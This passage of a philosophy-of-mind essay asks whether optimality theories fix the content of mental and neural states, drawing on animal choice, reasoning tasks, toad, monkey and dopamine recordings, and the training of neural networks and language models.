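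Rahnev and Denison concluded that researchers should stop asking whether behaviour is optimal, not that people are generally bad at seeing. They recommended building detailed models of how an observer reaches a decision and testing each model on many tasks. This is good advice for anyone interested in content, because observers can perform equally well for different reasons. Two observers may both be right 80% of the time, one because she sees poorly and the other because he sees well but uses a poor criterion for deciding. Both would be judged "suboptimal", or "nearly optimal" if their errors were smaller.

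Some animals' choices can't fit any fixed scale of value. If a bee prefers one flower to another, adding a third flower that is worse than both should not change that preference. Sharoni Shafir, Tom Waite and Brian Smith reported in 2002 that honeybees and gray jays break this rule. In 2011, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman tested a slime mould, a single cell with no brain that likes oats and avoids light. They offered it foods that differed in quality and in how brightly lit they were. Its preferences between pairs of foods formed a consistent ranking, but adding an inferior third option made it more likely to choose one of the original two.

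A creature that scored each food independently and took the highest would not behave this way, so these creatures seem to judge each option by comparing it with the others on offer. A neuroscientist looking for cells that signal a food's value regardless of its alternatives might be looking for something the animal doesn't have. We learned this from a failure of the simplest kind of optimality, just as Kamil learned about the jays' rule from their leaving at the wrong time.

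However, the animals may not be making a mistake. In 2014, John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston showed that an animal can break the same rule while maximising its rate of food gain, because the options in front of it are a clue to what it will find soon. The bird in the prey model would be right to change its mind about a B after seeing something that suggested more As were coming. Whether a third flower is irrelevant therefore depends on what else is usually found with such flowers, and a laboratory animal may still be using expectations that were reasonable in the wild.

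Stephens was less convinced by a similar defence. Rats and pigeons often take a small reward now over a bigger one later, even when waiting would bring in more food over the whole session. They may do this because they expect to be interrupted, but nothing interrupted them in these experiments, and Stephens thought the preference was too strong for this to be the full explanation. He also noted that honeybees do pass up immediate gains for larger ones later.

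### The card puzzle, and a way to make the wrong answer right

The logic puzzle that only five of 128 students solved is called the Wason selection task, after the psychologist Peter Wason. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards you must turn over to find out whether all four follow the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel with an odd number breaks the rule. Most people choose E and 4, or E alone. Turning over the 4 doesn't help, because the rule allows any letter on its back.

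In 1994, Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that people are behaving sensibly but doing a different task. In ordinary life, we want to learn whether a rule holds in general, and we can't check every case. Suppose you suspect that everyone who eats a restaurant's oysters falls ill, and the alternative is that the oysters make no difference. One in ten diners eats the oysters, and one in five of all diners falls ill. You could ask somebody who is ill what they ate, which is like turning over the 4, or ask somebody who is well, which is like turning over the 7.

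If you start out undecided about whether oysters are dangerous, asking the ill diner should reduce your uncertainty by about 0.15 bits on average, and asking the healthy one by about 0.05. The popular choice of card is then the better one. You rarely learn much from healthy people because most of them didn't have oysters, whether or not oysters are dangerous.

But suppose that half the diners have oysters and four in five fall ill. Asking the ill diner then gives about 0.01 bits of information and asking the healthy one about 0.31, so the logician's card is much more informative. Oaksford and Chater's account therefore depends on people assuming that the things a rule mentions are rare. Even numbers aren't rare, so people would have to be applying a habit from everyday life to the cards. They may be doing this, and researchers can test it by varying how common those things are. Without such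 tests, we could make almost any choice of card look rational by picking suitable frequencies.

### Whether an optimal model can fail

Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made this complaint about a whole field in their 2012 paper *Bayesian just-so stories in psychology and neuroscience*. A *Bayesian* model describes someone as combining evidence with prior expectations according to the laws of probability, then choosing the option with the lowest expected loss. Bowers and Davis argued that researchers can change the prior expectations, the losses and the assumed quality of the evidence until the model matches whatever people do. They also argued that simpler models usually predict the data equally well, and that there was little or no evidence that neurons carry out Bayesian calculations.

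One of their cases was the perception of speed. Slow things look even slower when they are faint. This makes sense if the brain expects most things to move slowly and relies more on that expectation when the evidence is poor. But at higher speeds faint things can look faster, and a modeller can accommodate this too by giving the expectation, or prior, a different shape. Each step may be reasonable, but a prior inferred from people's errors can't explain those errors unless it also predicts something new.

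Tom Griffiths, Nick Chater, Dennis Norris and Alexandre Pouget replied in the same year that Bowers and Davis had misunderstood what Bayesian modellers were doing. They said that researchers use the general framework to build particular models, and that experiments can count against those models, but the framework by itself is not meant to be true or false of the mind. The models relate behaviour to the problem it solves, which helps to explain *why* people behave as they do. Most modellers, they said, do not claim that people are optimal or that brains literally carry out the calculations.

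Bowers and Davis answered that many papers in the field appear to make claims about optimality and about how the brain works. They added that if the modellers mean only to explain what behaviour is for, many readers have misunderstood them.

The charge is fair against a model whose priors come from the data it is supposed to explain. It doesn't apply to Ernst and Banks, who measured the reliability of each sense separately and so had no free parameters to adjust when they tested the two together. The reply by Griffiths and colleagues is also reasonable, but it limits what these models can show about what brain states represent. If a model explains only why a judgement is a good one, it gives no reason to say that the person's neurons represent a prior. That is a further claim about the mechanism, which Griffiths and colleagues say most modellers aren't making.

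### Counting the cost of thinking

One way to get closer to the mechanism is to treat thinking as something that uses up time and effort. In *resource-rational analysis*, which Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths set out in a 2020 paper of that name, a researcher first describes the problem a person faces. She then lists the procedures a mind like ours could use to solve it, and says what each one costs. The prediction is that people use the procedure $h$ with the highest value of

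$$\mathbb{E}[\text{usefulness of the result of } h] - \text{cost of running } h$$

Suppose you have to guess whether a ball will come out on the left or the right. Each time you imagine how it might go, you have a 70% chance of imagining the correct side. If you go with the majority, you will be right 70% of the time after imagining it once, 78% after three times and 84% after five. If you gain 1 point for a correct guess and lose 0.05 points each time you imagine it, you should imagine it once and answer. If you lose only 0.02 points each time, you should imagine it five times.

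Someone who stops after one try will say "right" on 30% of the occasions when "left" is the better bet. By the ordinary standard this is irrational, since always saying "left" would do better. Resource-rational analysis treats it as a good use of limited effort. It also predicts that people will take longer and make fewer mistakes if we raise the prize for a correct guess, which doesn't follow from simply calling them irrational.

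Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues have tested a similar prediction about *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to the number they started from. (The social security numbers that affected what people would pay for goods were anchors.) They propose that people start at the anchor, adjust their estimate in small steps, and stop when another step isn't worth the time. In experiments published in 2018, they found that people's estimates were more biased towards the anchor when taking longer was heavily penalised, and less biased when mistakes were heavily penalised.

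This is a claim about mechanism that could have turned out to be false, and many optimal models make no such claim. But its content comes from the list of procedures, which the researcher has to draw up from what she already believes about minds. She can also adjust how much effort each procedure is assumed to take. If people don't use a procedure that looks good, she can always suppose that it is more tiring than it seems. The remedy is to measure the effort in one task and keep that value fixed in the next, as Ernst and Banks did with reliability.

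Different procedures may also respond to time pressure in the same way. People might move away from the anchor in steps, or they might work out an answer from what they know and combine it with the anchor, giving the anchor more weight when they are in a hurry. Both procedures could produce equally biased final estimates that change equally with time pressure. An experimenter might tell them apart by demanding an answer at an unexpected moment. People who adjust in steps should give answers further from the anchor the later they are interrupted, while people who combine an answer with the anchor should have no new estimate to give until they have worked one out.

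## Recordings from brains and the content assigned to neurons

When two procedures would lead to the same behaviour, a neuroscientist can look for a difference between them in the animal's neurons. She still has to say what the activity of those neurons is about, and her first idea often comes from a theory of what the whole animal is doing, such as hunting, choosing or learning. If the theory is only a source of ideas, she can discard it once she has recorded from the neurons and stimulated them, but she can't if the constitutive claim is true, because the neurons' content then depends on what the theory describes.

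### Toads and moving bars

From the 1960s, the biologist Jörg-Peter Ewert moved pieces of black cardboard past toads and counted how often the toads turned to catch them. The toads took some interest in a 2.5-millimetre square. When Ewert lengthened the square along its direction of movement, so that it travelled like a worm, they turned towards it more often, up to a certain length. When he lengthened it across its direction of movement, they lost interest. The same strip could therefore look like prey or not, depending on which way it moved.

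Cells known as T5-2 have this preference, but none of the cells that carry signals out of the toad's eye do. T5-2 cells are in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain. Ewert's group recorded from them in freely moving toads. When a strip 20 millimetres long moved lengthwise, a T5-2 cell fired a burst just before the toad turned towards it. When the same strip was upright as it moved, the cell hardly fired and the toad didn't try to catch it. The researchers then damaged the pretectum, a nearby region that normally inhibits these cells. After this, the cell fired strongly at the upright strip, and the toad turned to catch that too.

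This is good evidence that the cells meet the condition in premise 3a, though the damage may have affected other cells too. It doesn't settle what the firing means. Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, considers *food* and *worm-like* as possible meanings. A cardboard strip raises the same question as the frog's lead pellet, but she also describes the opposite case, a stunned cricket that someone moves sideways. The cricket is still food, but it doesn't normally make the cells fire. If brain damage made them fire at it, the firing would be correct if it means *food* and incorrect if it means *worm-like*.

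In her 2017 book, Neander argued that the firing of a toad's T5-2 cells represents a worm-like shape. According to the review *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, she relied on two principles. A perceptual state must normally be causally sensitive to what it represents, and the brain must extract visual content from the retinas. Nutritional value meets neither requirement. *Seeing Past Causes* (Collier, 2018) gives an example from nature. The red earthworm *Eisenia foetida* tastes unpleasant to toads and is not their prey, but it makes their T5-2 cells fire and they try to catch it.

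Even so, Collier thinks the cells have two contents, *wormy* and *prey*. The first explains how the circuit works, and the second explains why snapping is appropriate. On this view, the cells represent the earthworm's shape correctly but misrepresent it as prey, much as a smoke alarm set off by burnt toast correctly signals smoke but wrongly signals fire. This position is coherent, but it means giving up the search for a single content that makes each burst of firing simply correct or mistaken.

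The recordings also include a result that neither content explains very well. T5-2 cells respond very weakly in toads that have eaten their fill, and in hungry toads during the mating season. A worm is just as worm-like and just as nutritious at those times, so if the cells' function is to indicate something worm-like or nutritious, they are failing to perform it. The weak response makes more sense if the firing means something closer to *catch that*, since a full toad has no reason to catch anything.

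Martínez, in *A Mark of the Mental*, another review of Neander's book, doubts that causal sensitivity can settle the matter. What we count as the cause of an event depends on the context. The scientists who first described these responses in frogs wrote of a system for detecting a bug, and in many contexts it is perfectly reasonable to say that the animal responds to bugs by responding to how they look. Martínez also points out a problem for anyone who looks for whatever the cells discriminate best. If a bug affects the cells only through the light that reaches the eye, then

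$$I(\text{light};\text{cells}) \ge I(\text{bug};\text{cells})$$

because the cells can't contain any information about the bug that was not already in the light. By this standard, the cells would represent patterns of light on the retina.

Another of the toad recordings offers a partial answer. A 10-millimetre strip at a distance of 10 centimetres and a 20-millimetre strip at 20 centimetres take up the same angle in the toad's view. Cells in the retina respond to this angle, but in a toad that is free to move, the tectal cells respond to the strip's real size. This is consistent with the inequality, because the light contains clues to distance, such as how the image shifts as the toad moves. The tectal cells therefore follow a simple property of the object rather than a simple property of the image, which seems a good reason to say they are about the object. But when the researchers paralysed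 toads with a drug, the tectal cells followed the angle too, so an experimenter who recorded only from paralysed toads would have been misled about what the cells respond to in a moving toad.

### Whether selection helped to explain the toad

Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, accepts that Neander has found the best description of what the T5-2 cells respond to. But she thinks selection played no part in explaining how toads recognise prey. Scientists explained this by identifying the cells and working out what makes them fire, and only then could anyone say what the cells were selected for. Egan regards the content as a "gloss", a convenient way of describing the cells' responses that adds nothing of theoretical importance.

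Research on zebrafish seems to fit her account of the order of events. *Retinotectal circuitry of larval zebrafish is adapted to detection and pursuit* reports that signals about prey-like objects and signals about looming ones enter different layers of the young fish's tectum. The paper's discussion then proposes that natural selection favoured such specialised wiring, but finding the layers did not depend on this proposal.

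However, biologists rely on what they know about an animal's life well before they interpret their recordings. *From perception to behavior*, a review of how young zebrafish hunt, reports that small spots, 5 to 8 degrees across, make the fish approach, while larger ones make them retreat. A researcher would be unlikely to compare these spots without knowing that the fish hunt small animals and are hunted by larger ones. Ewert likewise chose to test worm-like movement because toads eat worms. This knowledge helps researchers choose what to test, but that supports only the instrumental claim, since a lucky guess about which shapes to try would have led to the same discoveries.

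Egan's own account allows for mistakes without appealing to history. Suppose scientists interpret some states of a machine as numbers and find that it adds them. If it goes from the states for 57 and 43 to the state for 99, it has made a mistake, however the machine came to exist. This works well for addition, where we know the right answer. It is harder to apply to the toad, because when a toad snaps at cardboard, its circuit may be computing correctly whether the cardboard is worm-like, or making a mistake about whether it is prey. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about a brain area that responds to human faces. A response to an electric socket that looks like a face is an error only if we assume that the area's task is to find people.

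Neander raises a different objection to the view that content depends on what researchers find useful. Researchers' aims are themselves about something, so explaining content by those aims assumes what needs explaining. This is a serious problem for a general theory of the mind, but a less serious one for Egan's treatment of toads. Neander allows that someone could consistently say that people have real aims while the content of cells is only a gloss added by researchers.

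Selection would matter more if it could settle cases in which experts agree on everything about the cells. Toads that an experimenter regularly feeds by hand learn to treat a moving hand as prey. Since the hand comes with a mealworm, whether this is a mistake depends on whether we go by the toad's own life or its ancestors' lives, as with the tame mouse. We can't find out which standard to use by recording from the toad.

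### Juice for monkeys

In 1999, Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher published recordings from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex that helps to direct a monkey's eyes and attention. Neuroscientists had usually described LIP cells by what the monkey was looking at or where it was about to look. Platt and Glimcher started instead with a theory of choice. They reasoned that if an animal ought to choose by weighing how much it could gain from each action against how likely the gain is, some of its neurons should respond to those two quantities.

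Monkeys looked at a light in the middle of a screen while two other lights were on. The middle light then changed colour to show which of the other two they had to look at to get juice. In some blocks of trials, one of the two lights led to more juice than the other. In others, the amounts were equal, but one light was more likely to be the right one. Platt and Glimcher compared trials in which the monkeys saw the same lights and made the same eye movement. Many cells fired more before the instruction when a movement to the light they responded to would bring more juice or was more likely to be required. When the monkeys could choose freely, the cells' activity and the monkeys' choices both varied with how much juice each light had been bringing.

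The theory led Platt and Glimcher to vary amounts and probabilities that other researchers had usually kept fixed. It also suggested what the two effects had in common. An even chance of four drops and a certainty of two drops have the same expected gain,

$$0.5 \times 4 = 1 \times 2 = 2$$

so a cell that encodes expected gain should respond equally to both. The correlations alone would have given us only two separate facts about the cells.

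A later experiment by Michael Dorris and Glimcher depended even more on the theory. Monkeys played a game against a computer, each in the role of an employee who could work or shirk. Suppose working always earns one drop, and shirking earns two unless the computer pays to inspect, in which case it earns nothing. If the computer inspects half the time, both options are worth one drop on average. Game theory predicts that if inspections become more expensive for the computer, the monkey will shirk more often, but the two options will remain equally attractive. Dorris and Glimcher reported in 2004 that the monkeys' choices shifted roughly as predicted, while the activity of LIP cells followed the relative attractiveness of the options and not how often the monkeys chose them.

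The steady firing is striking because no one could have predicted it just by watching where the monkeys looked. The result still depends on the monkeys finding both options equally attractive, which game theory predicts by assuming that players respond well to each other. If the monkeys were only roughly at equilibrium, we could learn less from the steady firing.

### Whether the cells signal value or attention

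A monkey is likely to pay more attention to a light that might bring a lot of juice. In 2004, John Maunsell pointed out that experiments on attention and reward often used almost the same method, since both made a place more rewarding to look at and measured what happened in the brain. The researchers called the result "attention" or "expected reward" depending on the question they had started with.

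Marvin Leathers and Carl Olson separated a cue's value from its importance by showing monkeys some cues that predicted rewards and others that predicted penalties. A large penalty is worth less than a small one, but it deserves more attention. In 2012, they reported that LIP cells fired more for the cue that predicted the large penalty, even though the monkeys preferred the small one. They concluded that the cells signalled how important a cue was, not the value of looking at it. In 2013, a group that included Platt and Glimcher argued that the data did not support such a strong conclusion.

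Their disagreement is about what the cells do, so recordings can help to resolve it. If the cells signalled value, they should have fired less for the large penalty. The monkeys' choices between amounts of juice could not distinguish value from importance, because the more valuable option in those choices is also the more important one.

Even if LIP cells do signal value, they don't seem to do so on a fixed scale. Kenway Louie, Lauren Grattan and Glimcher reported in 2011 that a cell's response to one option fell when the others became more valuable. They modelled this by dividing each option's value by a total that includes the values of all the options. In a simplified version, an option worth 2 would get a response of 2/4 next to another worth 2, but only 2/8 next to one worth 6. A signal like this might help to explain why an extra flower can change how bees choose between two others.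 We should also be careful about saying that a cell represents what an option is worth, because its response can depend on the other options too.

Experiments that switch off LIP have had mixed results. In 2016, Leor Katz and colleagues found that switching it off had no measurable effect on monkeys' judgements of which way a cloud of dots was moving, although LIP cells were active during the task just as a decision signal should be. In 2019, Yang Zhou and David Freedman reported that switching it off did impair similar judgements. These decisions were about dots rather than juice, but they show that a cell can carry a suitable signal without it being obvious that the animal uses it.

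### Choosing well without values

In 2021, Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv published *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)*. The orbitofrontal cortex is an area above the eyes where many cells' activity varies with how much an animal likes what is on offer. Hayden and Niv didn't dispute this, but they questioned whether the brain normally puts every option on a common scale of value and compares the results. As with Savage's theorem, an animal's choices can fit such a scale, or several, without anything in the animal calculating values. Hayden and Niv suggested that animals might instead learn directly what to do.

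Suppose one lever gives 1 drop of juice and another gives 0.9. A monkey that learns values will end up with estimates close to 1 and 0.9, and pull the lever with the higher estimate. Another monkey has only a tendency to pull each lever. That tendency strengthens when a pull gives more juice than the monkey has been getting on average, and weakens when it gives less. The tendency to pull the better lever will keep growing until the monkey hardly ever pulls the other one. This monkey keeps track of an average, but it has no estimate of how much juice each lever gives.

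A cell that reflected the second monkey's tendencies would fire more for the better lever, and a researcher could easily mistake it for a value cell. She could try to tell the monkeys apart by doubling the reward from both levers. A cell that encodes value should eventually double its response, while a cell that encodes the tendency to choose may barely change, because the monkey was already choosing the better lever. But a cell that encodes one value divided by the total won't change either, so this test would fail for LIP cells as Louie and colleagues describe them. The inspection game is a better test, because the monkeys' tendencies changed while the cells' activity stayed about the same. This counts against the simplest version of the view that LIP cells encode the tendency to choose.

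Stimulating the brain has also provided some evidence that neurons encode value. In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues offered monkeys different juices while passing electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex. A weak current during one offer could make the monkeys more likely to accept it, as if it had become more valuable. A strong current made their choices more erratic. The researchers concluded that choices depend on the values encoded by cells in this area. The experiment shows that the area matters for the choice, but it may not rule out Hayden and Niv's alternative, because strengthening a tendency to choose a juice would also make a monkey accept it more often.

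The theory of the whole animal contributed more to research on monkeys than to research on toads. It provided the quantities to look for and the prediction about the inspection game. But Hayden and Niv's monkey fits the theory of good choice as well as a monkey that calculates values does, so the theory gives us no reason to prefer one account of a monkey's cells to the other.

### Better or worse than expected

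Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons in the midbrain release across large parts of the brain. The leading account of what these neurons signal comes from *temporal-difference learning*, a method that computer scientists developed for learning to predict rewards. Let $V(s)$ be the total future reward that a learner expects in situation $s$. If it then gets a reward $r$ and moves to situation $s'$, its *prediction error* is

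$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The first two terms are what the learner now has reason to expect, and the last is what it expected a moment ago. As before, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards.

Suppose there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$) and nothing follows the reward. If the learner expected 0.6 and gets a reward of 1, the error is $1 - 0.6 = +0.4$. If it gets nothing, the error is $0 - 0.6 = -0.6$. The learner then moves its expectation a little in the direction of the error. If the reward comes six times out of ten, the errors average $0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0$, so the expectation stays near 0.6. If a tone raises the learner's expectation from 0 to 0.6, the tone itself produces an error of +0.6.

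In *A neural substrate of prediction and reward* (1997), Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared this method with Schultz's recordings from monkeys. When a monkey got juice without warning, its dopamine neurons fired a burst. After the monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, the neurons fired at the cue and no longer at the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, they fired less than usual at the time it was due. This dip makes sense if the neurons signal the difference between what the monkey got and what it expected, but it is hard to explain if they just signal that something pleasant has happened, since nothing happens at that moment.

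In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg, Patricia Janak and colleagues tested whether the signal also causes learning. They used an effect called *blocking*. If a rat has learned that a sound means sugar water, and a light then comes on together with the sound, the rat learns little about the light, because it already expects the sugar and there is no error to learn from. The researchers activated the rats' dopamine neurons with light from an optical fibre just as the sugar arrived. When the cue light later came on without the sound, these rats were more likely than others to look for sugar.

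The temporal-difference account predicts this result, and it is hard to see why anyone would have tried the experiment without some theory of learning from surprise. But the rats may instead have enjoyed the stimulation and treated it as extra sugar. In the formula, adding 0.5 to the reward adds 0.5 to the error, so the rats would learn the same thing either way. "Reward" may also be too narrow, because in 2017 Melissa Sharpe, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and colleagues reported that activating the neurons helped rats learn a connection between two neutral cues when there was no reward.

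### Looking back for causes

In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Mohan Namboodiri and colleagues proposed an account of dopamine in which animals look back from a reward and learn what usually came before it. On the standard view, animals look forward from a cue and learn how likely a reward is to follow.

Imagine that a click comes before every reward, but only one click in ten leads to a reward. Looking forward, the click is a poor predictor, with $P(\text{reward} \mid \text{click}) = 0.1$. Looking back, it is a perfect clue to what might have caused the reward, with $P(\text{click} \mid \text{reward}) = 1$. An animal that knows how often clicks and rewards occur can calculate one probability from the other:

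$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{click}) = \frac{P(\text{click} \mid \text{reward})\,P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{click})}$$

On this account, a burst of dopamine means roughly that something has happened whose causes are worth finding. This will often coincide with a better-than-expected reward.

Jeong and colleagues tested the two accounts by giving thirsty mice drops of sugar water at random times and measuring dopamine release. If dopamine signals prediction errors, each drop should cause less release as the mice learn to expect sugar in that place. On the rival account, each drop should cause more as the mice learn that sugar matters. The response increased. The researchers concluded from a series of such tests that dopamine conveys causal associations rather than prediction errors.

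Other researchers have defended the standard account. Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues trained mice to expect water after a smell, then started giving them extra water between trials. They reported in 2025 that the mice's dopamine response to the smell fell if the extra water came without warning, but not if another smell came before it. They argued that the account by Jeong and colleagues could not explain this difference. Temporal-difference learning could, because water without warning raises the reward expected while waiting, so the smell is less of an improvement. This explanation depends on how a modeller divides the waiting time into situations, and critics of Bayesian models object to this kind of freedom. Qian and colleagues partly answered the objection by training neural networks to reduce prediction errors. The networks developed similar divisions without having them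 built in.

Some of the evidence since 2022 favours the rival causal account. Eric Garr, Janak and colleagues reported in 2024 that weakening the link between one cue and its reward changed rats' dopamine in ways that fitted the causal account better than a standard prediction-error model. In 2026, Dennis Burke, Namboodiri and colleagues reported that mice needed about a tenth as many rewards to learn a cue's meaning if the rewards came ten times further apart. A simple temporal-difference learner takes a fixed step after each error, so it wouldn't need fewer rewards when they came further apart, though a modeller could change the step size.

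Luke Coddington, Sarah Lindo and Joshua Dudman proposed a third reading in 2023. They found that the effects of stimulating dopamine neurons in mice fitted a model that directly learns what to do, much as Hayden and Niv suggest, with dopamine controlling how fast it learns. On this reading, a burst would mean something like *learn a lot from this*.

It is too early to say which account is right. They predict different results in particular experiments, so researchers can make progress in choosing between them, which they can't do with *food* and *worm-like*. The theories of learning are also essential here in a way that selection was not for the toad, because without them nobody would have thought to measure whether dopamine rises or falls over hundreds of random drops of sugar water. But a successful learner could use any of the three methods, so mice learning well is not evidence for one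 over the others.

### A report, a command or both

If the standard account is right, a burst of dopamine could be a report that the reward was better than expected, or a command to expect more next time. Nicholas Shea, whose version of teleosemantics doesn't require senders and receivers, argued in a 2014 paper that it is both. He also argued that the signal is about another representation, because it concerns the gap between the reward and the value the brain had assigned to an action.

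In his 2018 book, Shea asks which relation between a signal and the world explains why a system succeeds. Roughly, a signal describes a condition if the system does well because the signal occurs when that condition holds. It directs the system towards a condition if the system does well because the signal brings that condition about. In our example, the learner expects 0.6 and receives a reward of 1, so the signal is +0.4. If the learner moves its expectation a tenth of the way towards the reward, the expectation rises to 0.64. The learner does well because the signal occurs when its expectation is too low and then raises it. If either link were missing, its predictions wouldn't improve.

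This seems right for a learner that uses the signal only to adjust its expectations. It also sensibly describes Steinberg's rats, at least if the stimulation was not itself a reward. The signal falsely reported that the sugar was better than expected, and the rats carried out the command. If we read the signal as only a command, we could say that it made the rats' predictions worse, but not that it was false.

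Dopamine also affects how vigorously animals move, and it reaches many regions that may respond to it differently. If one region uses a burst to change expectations and another uses the same burst to speed up a movement, the burst may not be a single command to both, but it could still be the same report to both. Similarly, the beavers responded to the same slap by fetching their young or diving. This gives us some reason to put the descriptive reading first, though how strong a reason depends on whether different regions really do receive the same signal.

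### What a perfect recording would leave open

Recordings can distinguish some mechanisms that behaviour couldn't. A great tit that restarts a timer after every good insect might eat nearly the same food on an ordinary day as one that keeps an average of the last few hours. But in the first bird, some brain activity should return to the same level after each good insect, while in the second bird it should drift over hours as good insects become scarcer. If an experimenter then changed this activity and the bird became choosier, we would know which quantity the bird was using, without assuming that it forages well.

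We could not learn everything about an animal's goals in this way, even if dopamine turned out to be a perfect prediction error. Consider again the mouse that values being in its burrow, and the peculiar mouse that loves to approach its burrow and hates to enter it. The second mouse's rewards differ from the first's by $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Once both have learned what to expect, their values differ as well, with $V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s)$. The second mouse's prediction error is therefore

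$$\delta' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\big[V(s') - \Phi(s')\big] - \big[V(s) - \Phi(s)\big] = \delta$$

Suppose each mouse comes near its burrow, where $\Phi$ is 5, and finds the burrow collapsed, with nothing left to gain. The first mouse expected 1 and gets 0, an error of −1. The second expected −4, because it hates going in, and gets −5, also an error of −1. Their dopamine neurons would respond identically. To tell the mice apart, we would have to find the cells that provide the reward or the value before the brain combines them, and we would need a reason other than the prediction error to call one of those signals the reward.

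Neander and Collier agree on which objects make the toad's T5-2 cells fire and on what the toad does next, so more recordings won't settle their dispute. They disagree about whether the content assigned to these cells should explain how the toad sees or why it is sensible for the toad to snap.

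## Whether training gives a neural network selected functions

Engineers can save a copy of a neural network at every stage of its training, along with the data that changed it, whereas nobody observed the evolution of the toad's T5-2 cells. If a state's content comes from its history, that content should be easiest to work out in a trained network. But this holds only if training can give a network's states functions, as natural selection does for biological states in theories such as Millikan's.

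### One set of weights

A neural network calculates its output by multiplying and adding numbers, and its *weights* are the numbers it multiplies by. A *language model* is a network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to each word, or part of a word, that might come next. The usual training method, *gradient descent*, uses a number called the *loss*, $L$, which is higher the worse the output is. For each weight $w$, the training program works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss, and moves the weight a little in that direction:

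$$w' = w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose a toy model has one weight, $w$, and gives the right word a probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, with a loss of $-\ln p$. If $w$ starts at 0, then $p$ is 0.5. When $\eta$ is 1, the first step raises $p$ to 0.62 and the second raises it to 0.71.

In natural selection, several variants exist at once and some leave more copies than others. The toy model only ever has one weight, with no rivals. Its new value was also untried when the program set it, whereas a selected function is something that earlier traits did. Neander's 1991 definition, which mentions genes and reproduction, doesn't apply to the model.

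The difference between gradient descent and selection may matter less than it seems. Suppose we train a network by making small random changes to its weights and discarding any change that raises the loss. If the changes are equally likely in every direction, the average of the changes we keep points in the same direction as a gradient descent step. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proves that training by mutation is equivalent to gradient descent with added random noise, in the limit of very small mutations. It also reports simulations in which the correspondence appeared with larger mutations.

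Someone who counts training by mutation as selection, but not training by gradient descent, must therefore accept that two networks could take almost the same path to almost the same weights and yet only one would have states with content. Defenders of history-based theories already accept that physically identical creatures can differ in this way. But selection matters to their theories because it explains why a trait exists by what earlier traits of that kind did, and gradient descent explains a weight's value in much the same way. Each new value is untried at first, but later steps tend to undo it if it makes the loss worse.

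The philosopher Justin Garson has a broader notion of selection that might cover training. In *A generalized selected effects theory of function* (2016), he argues that a trait can get its function by helping its bearer to last, even if the bearer doesn't reproduce. But this has to happen within a population, which *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) defines as a collection of individuals that affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing. Hard pebbles last longer than soft ones, but their hardness doesn't get a function this way if the pebbles don't affect each other's chances of lasting.

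Even when engineers train only one network, the circuits inside it might form a population. Suppose two circuits both add to the score of the right word, and $p$ is the probability the network gives that word. If the first circuit adds nothing, $p$ is 0.5 and training pushes the second upwards with a strength of $1-p = 0.5$. If the first already adds 2.2, $p$ is 0.9 and the push on the second is only 0.1. Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, so a circuit that gets too little push will fade. This is close to what Garson requires, but it assumes that we can say where one circuit ends and another begins, and Gould and Lewontin warned against dividing up animals too confidently.

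Shea's theory does not require a population, since behaviour can also be stabilised by learning from feedback on its results. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies the theory to the training of language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also think learning may be enough. They add that engineers select among designs when building a network, as people do with any artefact.

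*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as artificial selection, in which the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. This seems a fair account of what the weights are for. But having a function isn't enough to have content, so we also need to know what the loss depended on.

Some parts of a trained network may have no function. Researchers once hoped to understand image-classifying networks through neurons that respond to a single class of image. According to *Position* (2026), which calls for studying how networks develop, these neurons turned out to be left over from early training. Anyone who looked only at the finished network could easily have attributed to them a function they no longer had. By contrast, researchers have followed *induction heads* through training. These circuits find an earlier occurrence of the current word and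 predict that the same thing will follow it again. A network's history can therefore be good evidence of what its parts do, even if it doesn't give them their content.

### What each stage of training rewards

Engineers usually begin by training a language model to predict text, a stage called *pre-training*. The loss for each word is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose that in the training text, "Sydney" follows "the capital of Australia is" six times out of ten, and "Canberra" follows it the other four times. The average loss is lowest if the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. It would be much higher if the model gave the correct answer, Canberra, a probability close to 1.

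Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most still write "Warsaw". A pre-trained model that answers "Warsaw" is now wrong about Poland, though it correctly predicts what most people write. Pre-training would not have discouraged this answer, so Williams concludes that the model's task is only to produce probable continuations. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) similarly concludes that it is hard to find a function directed at things in the world in the task of predicting missing words.

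Pre-training lacks a standard of success outside the data, and adding more kinds of data, such as video and sound, would not provide one. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would learn far more about how sights and sounds go together, but its task would still be to continue a recording.

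A later stage of training may provide it. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, reviewers compare a model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Engineers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training measures the model against the world, because reviewers are often told to prefer truthful answers. They call predicting the next word the model's proximate function, and producing true statements one of its ultimate functions. Williams agrees that the model's task can now include getting the facts right, because reviewers reject false answers for being false.

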